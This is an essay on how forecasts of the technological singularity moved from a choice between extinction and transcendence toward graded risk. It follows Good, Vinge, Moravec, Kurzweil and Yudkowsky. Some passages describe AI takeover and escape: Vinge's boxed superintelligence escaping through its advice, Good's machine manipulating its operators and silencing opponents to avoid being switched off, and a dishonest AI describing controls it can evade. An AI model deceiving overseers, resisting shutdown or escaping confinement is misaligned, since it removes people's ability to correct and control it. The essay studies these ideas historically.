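# From Extinction or Transcendence to Graded Risk: How Forecasts of the Technological Singularity Changed

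## What is the technological singularity, and which two outcomes was it said to have?

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which superhuman intelligence or runaway technical progress would make human affairs impossible to forecast. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s. Many of them expected humanity either to die out or to pass into a higher state.

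Most versions of the idea depend on superintelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined this as an intellect that far outperforms even the cleverest people in almost every area, from social skills and general wisdom to creative work in science. A program that excels only at chess does not qualify. Bostrom left open how anyone would build such an intellect.

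The usual route to the singularity is an intelligence explosion, a feedback process in which intelligent machines design more intelligent machines. The British statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave the standard argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. A machine that far outdoes every human at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, since designing machines is one of those activities, and those machines could design better ones again. Researchers now divide the process according to what improves. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, separates a loop in which AI improves software from loops in which it improves chip technology and chip production. Forethought expects AI to take over the software loop first. That loop also has the shortest delays, since training a model takes less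 time than building a chip factory.

A posthuman is a being that descends from humans, or was made by them, and has capacities far beyond those of any present human. Transcendence is the hoped-for outcome in which humans, or successors they would accept as their own, move beyond present biological and mental limits. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

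### Von Neumann's remark

The word "singularity" entered the subject through John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to found game theory and computer science. He never published the idea himself, but his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recorded it in a memorial article, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in the way people live. Together these seemed to point to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form.

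That sentence is all Ulam wrote about it. He did not put the words in quotation marks, date the conversation or say which of the two men chose the term. Later writers have been less careful. The futurist publisher Transpolitica, in *What is the Singularity?*, introduces the sentence with "Here's what he said", and the computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, says von Neumann forecast the singularity's arrival.

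Ulam mentions neither thinking machines nor extinction in his sentence about the singularity. Just before it, he reports von Neumann's worry that civilisation might come to care less for abstract science, and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future", which implies that human minds would still exist. Neighbouring sentences in an obituary are weak evidence, but nothing in the passage suggests that von Neumann was weighing extinction against transcendence. He did expect a calamity soon after the Second World War. Ulam mentions that fear separately, as a forecast that proved wrong, and does not connect it with the singularity.

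In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote that von Neumann seemed to be "still thinking of normal progress", whereas Vinge considered the creation of superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. Vinge had first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, according to an interview reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*.

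Ulam and Vinge also seem to have had different images in mind. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it has no limit there, not even infinity. It is not known whether Ulam meant the term technically. Vinge took his image from physics, writing in a 1983 article for the magazine *Omni*, which the dictionary quotes, that the coming change would be as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The singularity is that centre, where, as the Long Now Foundation explains, drawing on Stephen Hawking, the laws of science and the ability to predict break down. But Vinge's point about forecasting is really about the event horizon, the boundary around the centre that light from inside cannot cross.

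### Three meanings of one word

By 2007 people were using the word "singularity" for several distinct ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a theorist of machine intelligence, complained on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that they were mashing these ideas into "Singularity paste". He separated three schools of thought and distinguished each school's modest core claim from its much bolder strong claim.

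The school of accelerating change holds that each advance in technology speeds up the next, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change in the future. In its strong form, it claims that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, and that forecasters can therefore predict fairly precisely when artificial intelligence will arrive. Yudkowsky placed the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil in this school.

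Yudkowsky called Vinge's school of thought the "event horizon". Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make a future different in kind from anything in the past. The strong claim adds that nobody can know what a superhuman intelligence would do without being at least that intelligent. To predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves, for example, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. On this view, the future after superintelligence is absolutely unpredictable. Vinge, a fiction writer himself, had already argued in the *Omni* article that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

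The third school takes its name from Good's intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky counted himself a member. Its strong claim is that each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, which resembles the condition for a nuclear chain reaction. If that average is *k*, a single improvement leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1. With *k* at 0.9, the process yields ten improvements in all and dies out. With *k* at 1.1, the fiftieth round alone yields about 117, and growth continues until it reaches a physical limit. This school forecasts a sudden rise to superintelligence but gives no date, because the rise need not follow a smooth curve.

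Yudkowsky held that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI to 2099 is predicting what the event-horizon school calls unpredictable. They are also assuming that progress will keep its old pace after much faster minds take it over, which the explosion school denies. Eden later argued that every careful account of the singularity shares three features: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. He and Yudkowsky mostly agree, because these features match the modest core claims fairly well.

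The distinction is still useful. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the world was now in the singularity, and also described the transition as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. He was describing accelerating change, and someone can make that claim without predicting an intelligence explosion, let alone extinction or transcendence.

The meaning a writer has in mind also affects what they can claim about outcomes. Accelerating change alone does not imply that things will go well or badly. The strict event horizon is awkward for anyone who expects one of two outcomes, because if nothing beyond it can be foreseen, neither can the number of possible outcomes. Transpolitica defines the singularity as having outcomes "practically impossible to foresee", yet insists on "a stark duality of possible outcomes". It defends this by comparing the singularity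 to a nuclear bomb wired to a random trigger: nobody can predict when the bomb will go off, but anyone can predict devastation when it does. The comparison shows that an unpredictable event can have predictably large effects, but not that those effects must be either wonderful or terrible, since we already know which a bomb's will be. The intelligence explosion gives the two outcomes better support, because if one system becomes far more capable than everyone else in a short time, a great deal may depend on what that system is like.

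### One slogan, three claims

The two-outcome view is that the arrival of superhuman intelligence can realistically lead only to extinction or transcendence. The science-fiction writer David Brin, whom Transpolitica quotes, called these outcomes the negative and the positive singularity. In the positive one, ordinary people can join in spectacular advances but aren't forced to. Writers have used these terms for at least three claims that call for different evidence and different action, though the terms suggest a single thesis with two possible outcomes.

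One claim is that the outcome depends entirely on how well people design the machines' aims before the machines exist. Good wrote in 1959 that once machines had taken over the problems of science and technology, the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Machines would not have to hate people to destroy them. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) imagined people asking a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, which it does by turning all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

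In another version, extinction happens if superintelligence arrives too late. Good opened his 1965 paper with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". He did not say what would otherwise destroy humanity, beyond remarking that the machines might solve problems "created by microbes and men". Nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, later became a candidate. Bostrom put its deliberate misuse first in a rough ranking of the most likely sudden causes of extinction. Someone might release self-copying robots the size of bacteria, which looked easier to build than any defence against them. His list of questions that a forecaster would need to answer included how likely superintelligence was to come before advanced nanotechnology.

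The claim about aims is a reason to build a superintelligence carefully, while the claim about timing is a reason to build it soon. Suppose that in every year without superintelligence, some other technology destroys humanity with probability *h*. Suppose also that a superintelligence with the right aims would end this danger, and that one with the wrong aims would destroy humanity. If *q* is the chance of getting the aims right by building the machine now, waiting a year improves humanity's chances only if the year's work raises *q* by more than about *h* times *q*. With *h* at half a per cent and *q* at one half, the year must add more than a quarter of a percentage point. These numbers are invented and nobody knows the real ones, but anyone who argues for haste on Good's grounds, or for delay, is taking a position on both quantities.

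The remaining claim is that humanity ends because something else takes its place. This hardly describes two separate outcomes, since two people may agree on every fact about such a future and still disagree about whether to call it transcendence or extinction. Vinge asked what people should want if they could have their most extravagant hopes, and answered "that humans themselves would become their own successors". Good had raised the bleaker possibility that the human race would become "redundant".

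Suppose that in the year 2200 every thinking being on Earth runs on a computer and no biological human is left. These beings might all be copies of living people's minds, or engineers might have built them all from scratch and the last people died without children. *Homo sapiens* is extinct either way. But Bostrom defined existential risk in terms of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which continues in both cases. He described posthumans as beings "that we might one day be able to become", which fits the copied minds much better than the manufactured ones. Measuring the machines' abilities would not settle which description is right, because that depends on what people care about preserving: bodies, memories, values, or just the presence of someone who enjoys being alive.

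Eden instead ties the outcome to how the singularity comes about. In his account, "singularity" means either machine superintelligence, one of the greatest threats to human existence, or the enhancement of human minds, which would be humanity's "most magnificent transcendence". He blames much of the public confusion on people who mix the two up. His diagnosis is plausible, but the route does not determine the outcome. Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer than building AI, but admitted that some of his own proposals looked "a little scarey".

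The main texts, in order of date, are Good's papers of 1959 and 1965; Vinge's *Omni* article (1983); Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988); Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993); Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999); Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000); Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002); Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005); Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014); Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020); the scenario *AI 2027* (2025); and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

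## What did I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge say would happen to humanity?

Good's remark about utopia or extermination comes on the last page of a lecture he gave at IBM's research laboratory in December 1958. Most of the lecture is about the perceptron, an early artificial neural network, and how closely the designers of such machines should imitate the brain. Good had unusual experience with computing machinery. *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996) recounts that he worked for a time as the main statistician in Alan Turing's codebreaking team at Bletchley Park during the Second World War.

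In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) supposed that a machine costing perhaps $100 million might be good enough to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and nobody would need to work. He then wrote that the result could be utopia or extermination, a sentence that, read by itself, allows nothing in between.

Good also worried about speed, which fits this scheme less neatly. He thought a mechanical brain would be of little use until it approached a critical size, so the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and "give human beings a chance to adapt to the future situation". He wanted the extra time for people to adjust, rather than for getting the machines' aims right, which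 suggests he thought life alongside well-behaved machines might still go better or worse.

Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, give or take a factor of 1.5, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1988. His guess assumed that somebody would manage it within a century, which he considered more likely than not.

Three years later, Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* did not mention extermination. He put more effort into explaining why machine intelligence would not stop at the human level. Evolution needed billions of years to produce a human baby, but only the last million or so were spent in human form. Good inferred that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equivalent to a human baby would cost many times as much, but one equivalent to the baby Newton would cost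 only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

Good expected social and political problems to follow. Medicine would eliminate disease and so cause overpopulation, and cheap robots would cause unemployment. The machines would have to propose solutions to problems that their own existence had created. Good also feared conflict between rival machines, and thought there should eventually be only one "oracle", under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia built the first two, he expected the machines to hold a summit conference and connect themselves together. "Oracles of the world unite!" he wrote. The passage seems playful, and the only reason he gave for two machines with hostile owners to merge was that acting as one would be more efficient.

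Good guessed 1978 for "when all this will come to pass". He called it "odds on" that machine intelligence has no ceiling, but he also described what would happen if it did. Machines would then be "merely fantastically useful". They would translate languages, transform research and trade, and write music and poetry very quickly but without much inspiration. Any explosive progress would have to come from specially bred human geniuses, who might find a way through the ceiling. In this future, machines are very capable, but humanity neither dies out nor hands over to a superior mind.

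### A value with an uncertain sign

Later writers quote Good's 1965 paper, usually for its passage on the intelligence explosion. In it, Good also called for an ultraintelligent machine to be built early and tried to estimate what it would be worth. He took an existing estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times that, or one "megakeynes". But he added that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine could give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or make humanity redundant.

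That aside weakens Good's case for haste more than he seems to have noticed. He doubted that anyone would spend more than a thousandth of a keynes, about £100 million. If the machine's value is certainly positive, spending that much breaks even at a one-in-a-billion chance of success. Good did a rough calculation of this kind, but he did not include the possibility that the value was negative. If a bad machine would do as much harm as a good one would do good, and *p* is the probability that the machine turns out well, the expected value of building it is (2*p* − 1) megakeynes. This is negative when *p* is below ½, so a higher chance of building the machine makes the project worse.

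His other qualification was that the machine would be the last invention people need to make only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This safeguard is peculiar because people would have to trust the machine's answer before they could control it. A dishonest machine could describe controls that it knew how to evade, so the safeguard depends on the machine already being honest, which is most of what would make it safe.

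The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that people who quote the passage on the explosion almost always omit this proviso, along with Good's opening claim that survival depends on building the machine early. Good was the first to drop the proviso, when he restated the claim in his paper's conclusions. He wrote there that such a machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century and would be the last invention that man need make. He also predicted that it would "transform society in an unimaginable way", which is close to Vinge's later argument about prediction.

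### How Good changed his mind

Good's optimism had weakened by 1970. A timeline by the LessWrong contributor lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes a paper from that year in which Good explained why people could not count on switching the machine off. The machine might recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who would not fear for their jobs, and later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and eventually imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people would have to watch the motivation of machines as they watch that of politicians. He hoped an association would form to study safeguards, so that the subject would be thoroughly discussed by 1980.

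In a strange passage of the same paper, Good wrote that if machines replaced humanity and were not conscious, their society would carry on in a complex way with nobody there to find it interesting. He gave this "zombie world" a utility of zero. He judged that many human societies, in which most people lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, had negative utility, so the zombie world was preferable to those societies. Many people would reject that valuation, but anyone who accepts it has to place extinction somewhere in the middle of the scale of outcomes, above miserable survival.

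Good's reversal dates from 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote it in the third person, and according to Barrat, who quotes it, nobody read it out at the ceremony. In it, Good recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, which he said he had written during the Cold War, and added that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'" He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he called human beings lemmings.

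The report is true, with some limits. It rests on one document, which Barrat obtained from Leslie Pendleton, Good's longtime assistant and friend. Before finding the document, Pendleton had told Barrat that Good had changed his mind, which is some independent support. Good wrote "suspects", and he explained why machines would take over but not why they would then kill everybody. He did not give up the idea of an intelligence explosion, but he seems to have lost confidence that anyone would be in a position to choose the machines' aims. In 1962 he had wanted to put a single machine under the United Nations, and by 1998 he no longer believed that rival countries would hold back.

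### Vinge's argument in 1993

Vinge was a novelist and mathematician who taught at San Diego State University until he retired in 2000 to write full-time, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls his January 1983 column in *Omni* his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a passage from the column in which he predicts that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own and that the world will then "pass far beyond our understanding". In that passage, Vinge makes a claim about human knowledge and does not say whether anyone would survive.

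Vinge's 1993 essay, written for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor, opens more alarmingly. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". He allowed that humans might outlive the human era rather than go extinct, since he immediately asked whether people could guide events so as to survive. He later described the change as humankind's passing from centre stage.

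Vinge saw four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Engineers might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, together with its users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity. The link between people and computers might become so close that one could reasonably call the users superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain. Only the first is what people usually mean by artificial intelligence. In two of the others, humans are part of what surpasses them, which already blurs the line between being replaced and being transformed.

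Three of the routes depended largely on better computer hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. Vinge therefore said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because a critic had pointed out that enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising AI in thirty years. Good's date of 1978 passed without an ultraintelligent machine, and Vinge's window has four years left.

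Vinge considered that the singularity might never happen. Most participants at a 1992 workshop had thought that hardware as powerful as the brain was ten to forty years away, but a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe. If the minority was right, the machines of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Progress in hardware would then level off early in the new century, because people could not automate the increasingly complicated work of design. No machine would wake up, and the result would look like a golden age but also be the end of progress.

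Vinge thought that if the singularity was possible, it was unavoidable. Even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", work would continue, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or artistic advantage. A country that banned the research would only ensure that someone else got there first. Everyone would therefore have a motive to defect from a ban, but whether defectors would always succeed depends on how much the research costs and how easily they could hide it, neither of which Vinge discussed.

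He then took up two proposals for keeping a superhuman machine safe, both of which he attributed to Eric Drexler, the leading advocate of nanotechnology. The first was to confine the machine physically and use only its answers. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited access to data, by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. The prisoner could spend a decade planning a reply in a little over five minutes of the masters' time. Sooner or later, the prisoner's "helpful advice" would include something that led to its escape. The masters could protect themselves by ignoring all advice, but that would defeat the purpose of building the machine.

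The second proposal was to build rules into the machine's mind, like the laws that Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots. Vinge argued that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, though he did not claim that building them in was impossible. He expected competition to favour the more dangerous model. Like his objection to bans, this argument depends on competition. The single United Nations oracle that Good had imagined would have no rival, so a slower, safer design might do perfectly well.

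The prisoner in the house is only a human who thinks faster, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". He thought most speculation about superintelligence went no further. Strong superhumanity would involve a different kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog. If not, people who picture superintelligence as a faster version of themselves are probably mistaken.

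### More than two fates

Vinge wrote that the period after the singularity could be "pretty bad". He first named the physical extinction of the human race, which he covered in one sentence before saying that it might not be the scariest possibility.

Vinge was more frightened by the possibility that superhuman minds would treat people as people treat animals. He thought a world run by such minds would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, as controllers in machines or as parts of a larger intelligence. Some might only process signals. Others might be very like people, but with a single-minded dedication that would put them in a mental hospital today. They would not have to be flesh and blood, but they might be the closest thing to humans left. In the headline of its 1995 interview with Vinge, preserved in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, *Wired* also described machines as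 about to rule people as people have ruled animals.

Vinge remembered Good proposing that we treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us, though he could not find the source. He saw some hope in this rule. Superhuman minds might have a reason to be kind to humans if they expected to meet even greater minds. Vinge found the idea wonderful but admitted that it was hard to say what anyone would gain by following it, and that most of his friends did not believe it.

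The best outcome Vinge could imagine differs for two groups of people. Those who chose to change would become humanity's successors and could live for as long as they could make the universe last. Those who stayed as they were would receive benign treatment, perhaps even the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. This second group doesn't fit the view that humanity will either die out or transcend, because they would live comfortably as ordinary humans, at the discretion of beings they could not understand. People might reasonably disagree about whether that counts as success.

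The changed people would have problems too. Vinge argued that a mind that never grows cannot live forever, because within a few millennia it would only be repeating itself, like a loop of tape. So it has to grow, but once it has grown enough it may have little fellow-feeling for the person it began as. Strongly superhuman minds would probably also share thoughts at enormous speed, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and expand or shrink to suit the problem. This would fulfill some of humanity's happiest dreams, but Vinge noted that it also looked a lot like his own worst case, in which humanlike minds survive as components of something larger.

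Vinge concluded that the new era was "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes isolated minds that stay the same and communicate slowly. He thought some notion of ethics would still apply, perhaps with rules that distinguish self from others by how much information passes between them. His argument is more persuasive for some of the fates he described than for others. If two minds merge willingly, it may be unclear whether either has died. But an unaltered human whom the new minds neglect is still isolated and still communicates slowly, and the same may be true of the humanlike mind set to process signals forever. Nothing in Vinge's argument prevents us from saying that things have gone badly for them.

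### Fast and slow arrivals

In the 2000s Vinge paid more attention to how quickly the change would happen. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years and may have no definite beginning or end, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. He saw many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff. He thought a hard takeoff would resemble a natural disaster and would probably be beyond any rational planning. It might be set off by a harmless-looking experiment or happen at the climax of an arms race.

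Vinge therefore recommended work on amplifying human intelligence, although he had earlier found some of those proposals frightening. This work might not slow the transition, but it could let researchers keep up with events for longer and involve many thoughtful people. He accepted a friend's objection that humans carry millions of years of "bloody baggage" in their brains, while machines designed from scratch might be less destructive. In response, he proposed spreading the benefits widely and encouraging public research, since nobody could ban secret military research. Good had made a similar case in 1958 for lengthening the transition. Both men treated the transition's speed as something people could influence, and thought it would affect how well things went.

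Vinge also doubted that AIs would choose to exterminate humanity. In a talk in February 2007, he suggested that they would be wise enough to keep humans as a backup, because humans can function without massive connectivity. A questioner asked about the period in which AIs would be clever enough to kill everyone but not yet wise enough to refrain. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of the talk, Vinge replied that it would last "about four hours". Even if he was joking, four hours may be enough time for a very fast mind to kill everyone. The backup argument also gives AIs a reason to keep some humans, but that could mean very few.

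### Futures without a singularity

Vinge did not think any of this was certain to happen. In *Hardware Trends and Software Futures*, a talk to computer professionals in April 2005, he warned his audience against buying "a single grand projection" and offered four scenarios instead (Vinge, 2005). In one, semiconductor technology fails everywhere at once and brings down a civilisation that has put chips in everything. In another, hardware stops improving and programmers maintain old software forever. The third is the singularity. The fourth is "ubiquitous law enforcement", which requires only cheaper hardware and some malignant improvements in software, not a mysterious advance. He said the list did not cover every possible surprise.

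Vinge based the stagnant future on a rule he called Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law, under which the greatest possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If hardware doubles in power every two years, its logarithm rises by a fixed amount every two years, so exponential progress in hardware would allow only linear improvement in software. Vinge offered no data for the rule, and it is half a joke, but it shows how hardware could keep doubling in power for decades without producing an intelligence explosion.

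Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, developed this into a scenario called the Age of Failed Dreams. Large software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Nobody can use better chips, so manufacturers stop rushing to make them, and Moore's Law ends without reaching a physical limit. By 2040, elderly nerds are wandering around old-folks' homes asking where the singularity is. Vinge then described three ways history might continue.

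Vinge called the first scenario a return to MADness, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. Environmental stress drives nations back into nuclear confrontation, and they use the weapons in one "bad afternoon". In the Long Now Foundation's account, the survivors fall back to the Stone Age and gradually dwindle to extinction. In the Golden Age scenario, population declines peacefully to about three billion, education spreads, and people who stay young for centuries take a personal interest in the distant future. Vinge thought it reasonable that the species would become something greater after 20,000 or 50,000 years. He had therefore described both extinction and a kind of transcendence without superintelligence.

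In Vinge's third future, the Wheel of Time, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers because even the best planning eventually fails to prevent a very large disaster. Archaeologists and the "software dumpster divers" who recover lost programs become heroes. Vinge found this much more plausible than the Golden Age. He said nobody knows how deep such collapses would go or how long recovery would take, but the worst could probably kill everyone on Earth. He proposed founding self-sufficient settlements in space, which would require the cost of reaching orbit, then $5,000 to $10,000 a kilogram, to fall at least tenfold.

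Vinge still ranked the singularity above all of these, but with a qualification. According to the foundation's summary, he called it the most likely outcome of the next few decades. In his own notes for the talk, he called it "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome", and his notes for both talks of 2005 include the same qualification in slightly different words. Vinge gave no probabilities, but to take invented figures, someone who gave a 60 per cent chance to catastrophe, 25 per cent to the singularity and 15 per cent to everything else could agree with his notes while expecting no singularity at all. He complicated the ranking further in September 2005 by adding that the singularity itself could be catastrophic.

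## How did later futurists come to present a choice between transcendence and extinction?

Vinge considered a wide range of futures, including stagnation, collapse and comfortable irrelevance for humans. Other writers between the late 1980s and 2005 considered a narrower range. They expected machines to overtake people within about a lifetime, and most thought humanity stood to gain or lose everything, but they disagreed sharply about what to do.

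### Moravec's robot heirs

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted humanity's replacement five years before Vinge's 1993 essay, and he welcomed the prospect. *Mind Children* (1988) describes a "postbiological" world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but Moravec wrote that this future "is not oblivion". He thought that culture makes up a growing share of what humans pass on, and that they store it in libraries and computers as well as in their heads. Once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, he argued, culture can go on evolving without human bodies or DNA.

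Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article he adapted from the book, estimated how much computing power this would take. He started with the retina, the best-understood part of the nervous system. It sends about a million signals to the brain ten times a second, and a computer-vision program needs at least 100 instructions to compute each one, so the retina does the work of a billion instructions a second. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so Moravec multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise. This gave 10 trillion instructions a second, about a million times the power of a desktop computer of the time. The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a personal computer would match the brain in forty years.

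The estimate is crude, but at this rate of improvement, a tenfold error in the brain's computing power moves the date by only about seven years. Moravec later raised his figure tenfold, and in *Rise of the Robots* (1999) he expected machines to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. The calculation does not cover software. Moravec thought the software would come from robotics, as researchers added abilities to machines in roughly the order in which animals had evolved them, but he had no steady trend to support that part of the forecast.

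Moravec expected robots to replace humans gradually. *The Age of Robots* (1993) describes a period around 2050 in which robots do all the necessary work and people live on taxes paid by robot-run companies. Governments would keep lowering the retirement age towards birth, giving the "entire original-model human race" a long and comfortable retirement. He thought Switzerland and the richest Gulf oil states gave some idea of what this would be like. People would keep the vote, deny it to the robots, and write human rights and antitrust law into the companies' software.

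In *Superhumanism*, an interview with Moravec for *Wired*, the journalist Charles Platt (1995) objected that this arrangement seemed fundamentally unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He expected trouble to begin in space, where a bankrupt company might leave a research division of intelligent machines unsupervised. The machines would compete and evolve, and according to a summary of Platt's interview, their civilisation would eventually absorb the Earth.

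Moravec therefore thought humanity would end by being replaced, after a pleasant interval. He hoped to join the machines himself, because being "grandly upstaged" by them seemed disappointing, and he described how a robot surgeon might transfer a mind from a brain to a computer. But he would have called the result transcendence even if most people never made the move, because he regarded the robots as humanity's children. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, complained that Moravec's *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. The idea still has followers. Laura Spinney's *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (2026) describes a recent dinner in Silicon Valley where the host told a group of AI researchers that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about procreating biologically.

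### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil expected people to merge with the machines. He based his forecast on what he called the law of accelerating returns. As the political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini (2025) explain in *Making AI Inevitable*, the law holds that any single technology improves exponentially for a while and then levels off, following an S-shaped curve. Before progress stalls, another technology builds on the first and improves faster. Together these curves produce exponential growth that no single technology could sustain, so his forecast did not depend on Moore's law lasting forever. Kurzweil traced the same pattern back through human tools, brains and the first living things to the Big Bang, and forward to about 2045, when human and artificial intelligence would fuse. Intelligence would then spread from Earth and reorganise the matter of the universe for computation.

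Almost nothing could count as evidence against this law. If one technology reaches a plateau, Kurzweil can reply that the next curve hasn't started yet, so only a long and general stagnation would undermine it. Fisher and Severini point out that the historian Henry Adams had extended a curve in the same way in 1904, when he derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the repeated doubling of coal extraction. Adams later applied it to human thought, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

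Even if the law is correct, it describes how fast technology improves, not whether anyone survives. Kurzweil admitted that the danger was serious. Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) quotes him as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", and adding that he had always been accused of being an optimist. That estimate is consistent with a 40 per cent chance of disaster. Kurzweil saw history as heading towards transcendence, with extinction as an accident that might happen first.

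### Yudkowsky's race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky began by urging readers to reach the singularity "as fast as possible!", a goal he called an "Interim Meaning Of Life" in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a message announcing two new web pages. One of the pages argued that beings smarter than humans are utterly incomprehensible and that it is futile to discuss life after the singularity. These positions do not fit together well, because someone who can know nothing about life after the singularity has no obvious reason to hurry towards it.

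Two years later, in *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) listed reasons why superintelligences might leave humanity alone after the singularity, and gave each a rough probability. He thought it moderately probable that they would find an easy way out of our universe and leave an untouched world behind. He gave the same rating to the possibility that a superintelligence would conclude that all goals have zero value and stop. He gave a low probability to an archive in which people who had upgraded themselves beyond recognition kept their earlier selves running as backups, though he thought this would probably be the most fun for a human. Some entries are plainly ideas for science fiction, but in both moderately probable cases ordinary human life might go on much as before, which is neither extinction nor transcendence.

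Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), which he revised over the next two years, left much less room for such futures. He wrote it for Singularitarians, people who think the singularity is possible and desirable and work to bring it about. In his view, they would succeed if there was "at least one transhuman", meaning a mind beyond the human level, powerful enough to avert disaster and decide what should happen next. They would fail if some event sterilised the Earth and destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system, because then no singularity could ever happen.

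Yudkowsky knew that these definitions did not cover everything. He wrote that a war that killed billions of people would probably be "at least a partial failure", since most Singularitarians wanted to share the singularity with as much of humanity as possible. Read literally, the definitions also give a strange result if a superintelligent machine kills every human being. This would not be a complete failure, and could even be a success, because the machine is itself intelligent life and may be powerful enough to prevent further catastrophes. Yudkowsky now thinks that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In 1999 he expected the threat of extinction to come from nanotechnology, and saw AI as the way to prevent it.

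The plan follows from that belief. Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive if nobody changed the pace of research. He gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2012, then moved the date to 2010 or earlier after reports of breakthroughs and large investments. He expected AI in 2020 and uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, in 2040. AI would therefore come about ten years too late to prevent a war fought with nanotechnological weapons. He thought money and programmers could speed it up, so he set a deadline of 2010 for finishing the project and said 2005 would be better. He considered the thirty-year gap for uploading impossible to close. He warned people who would rather see a superintelligence grow from a human mind not to sabotage AI, because fighting between the two camps would make both kinds of singularity less likely.

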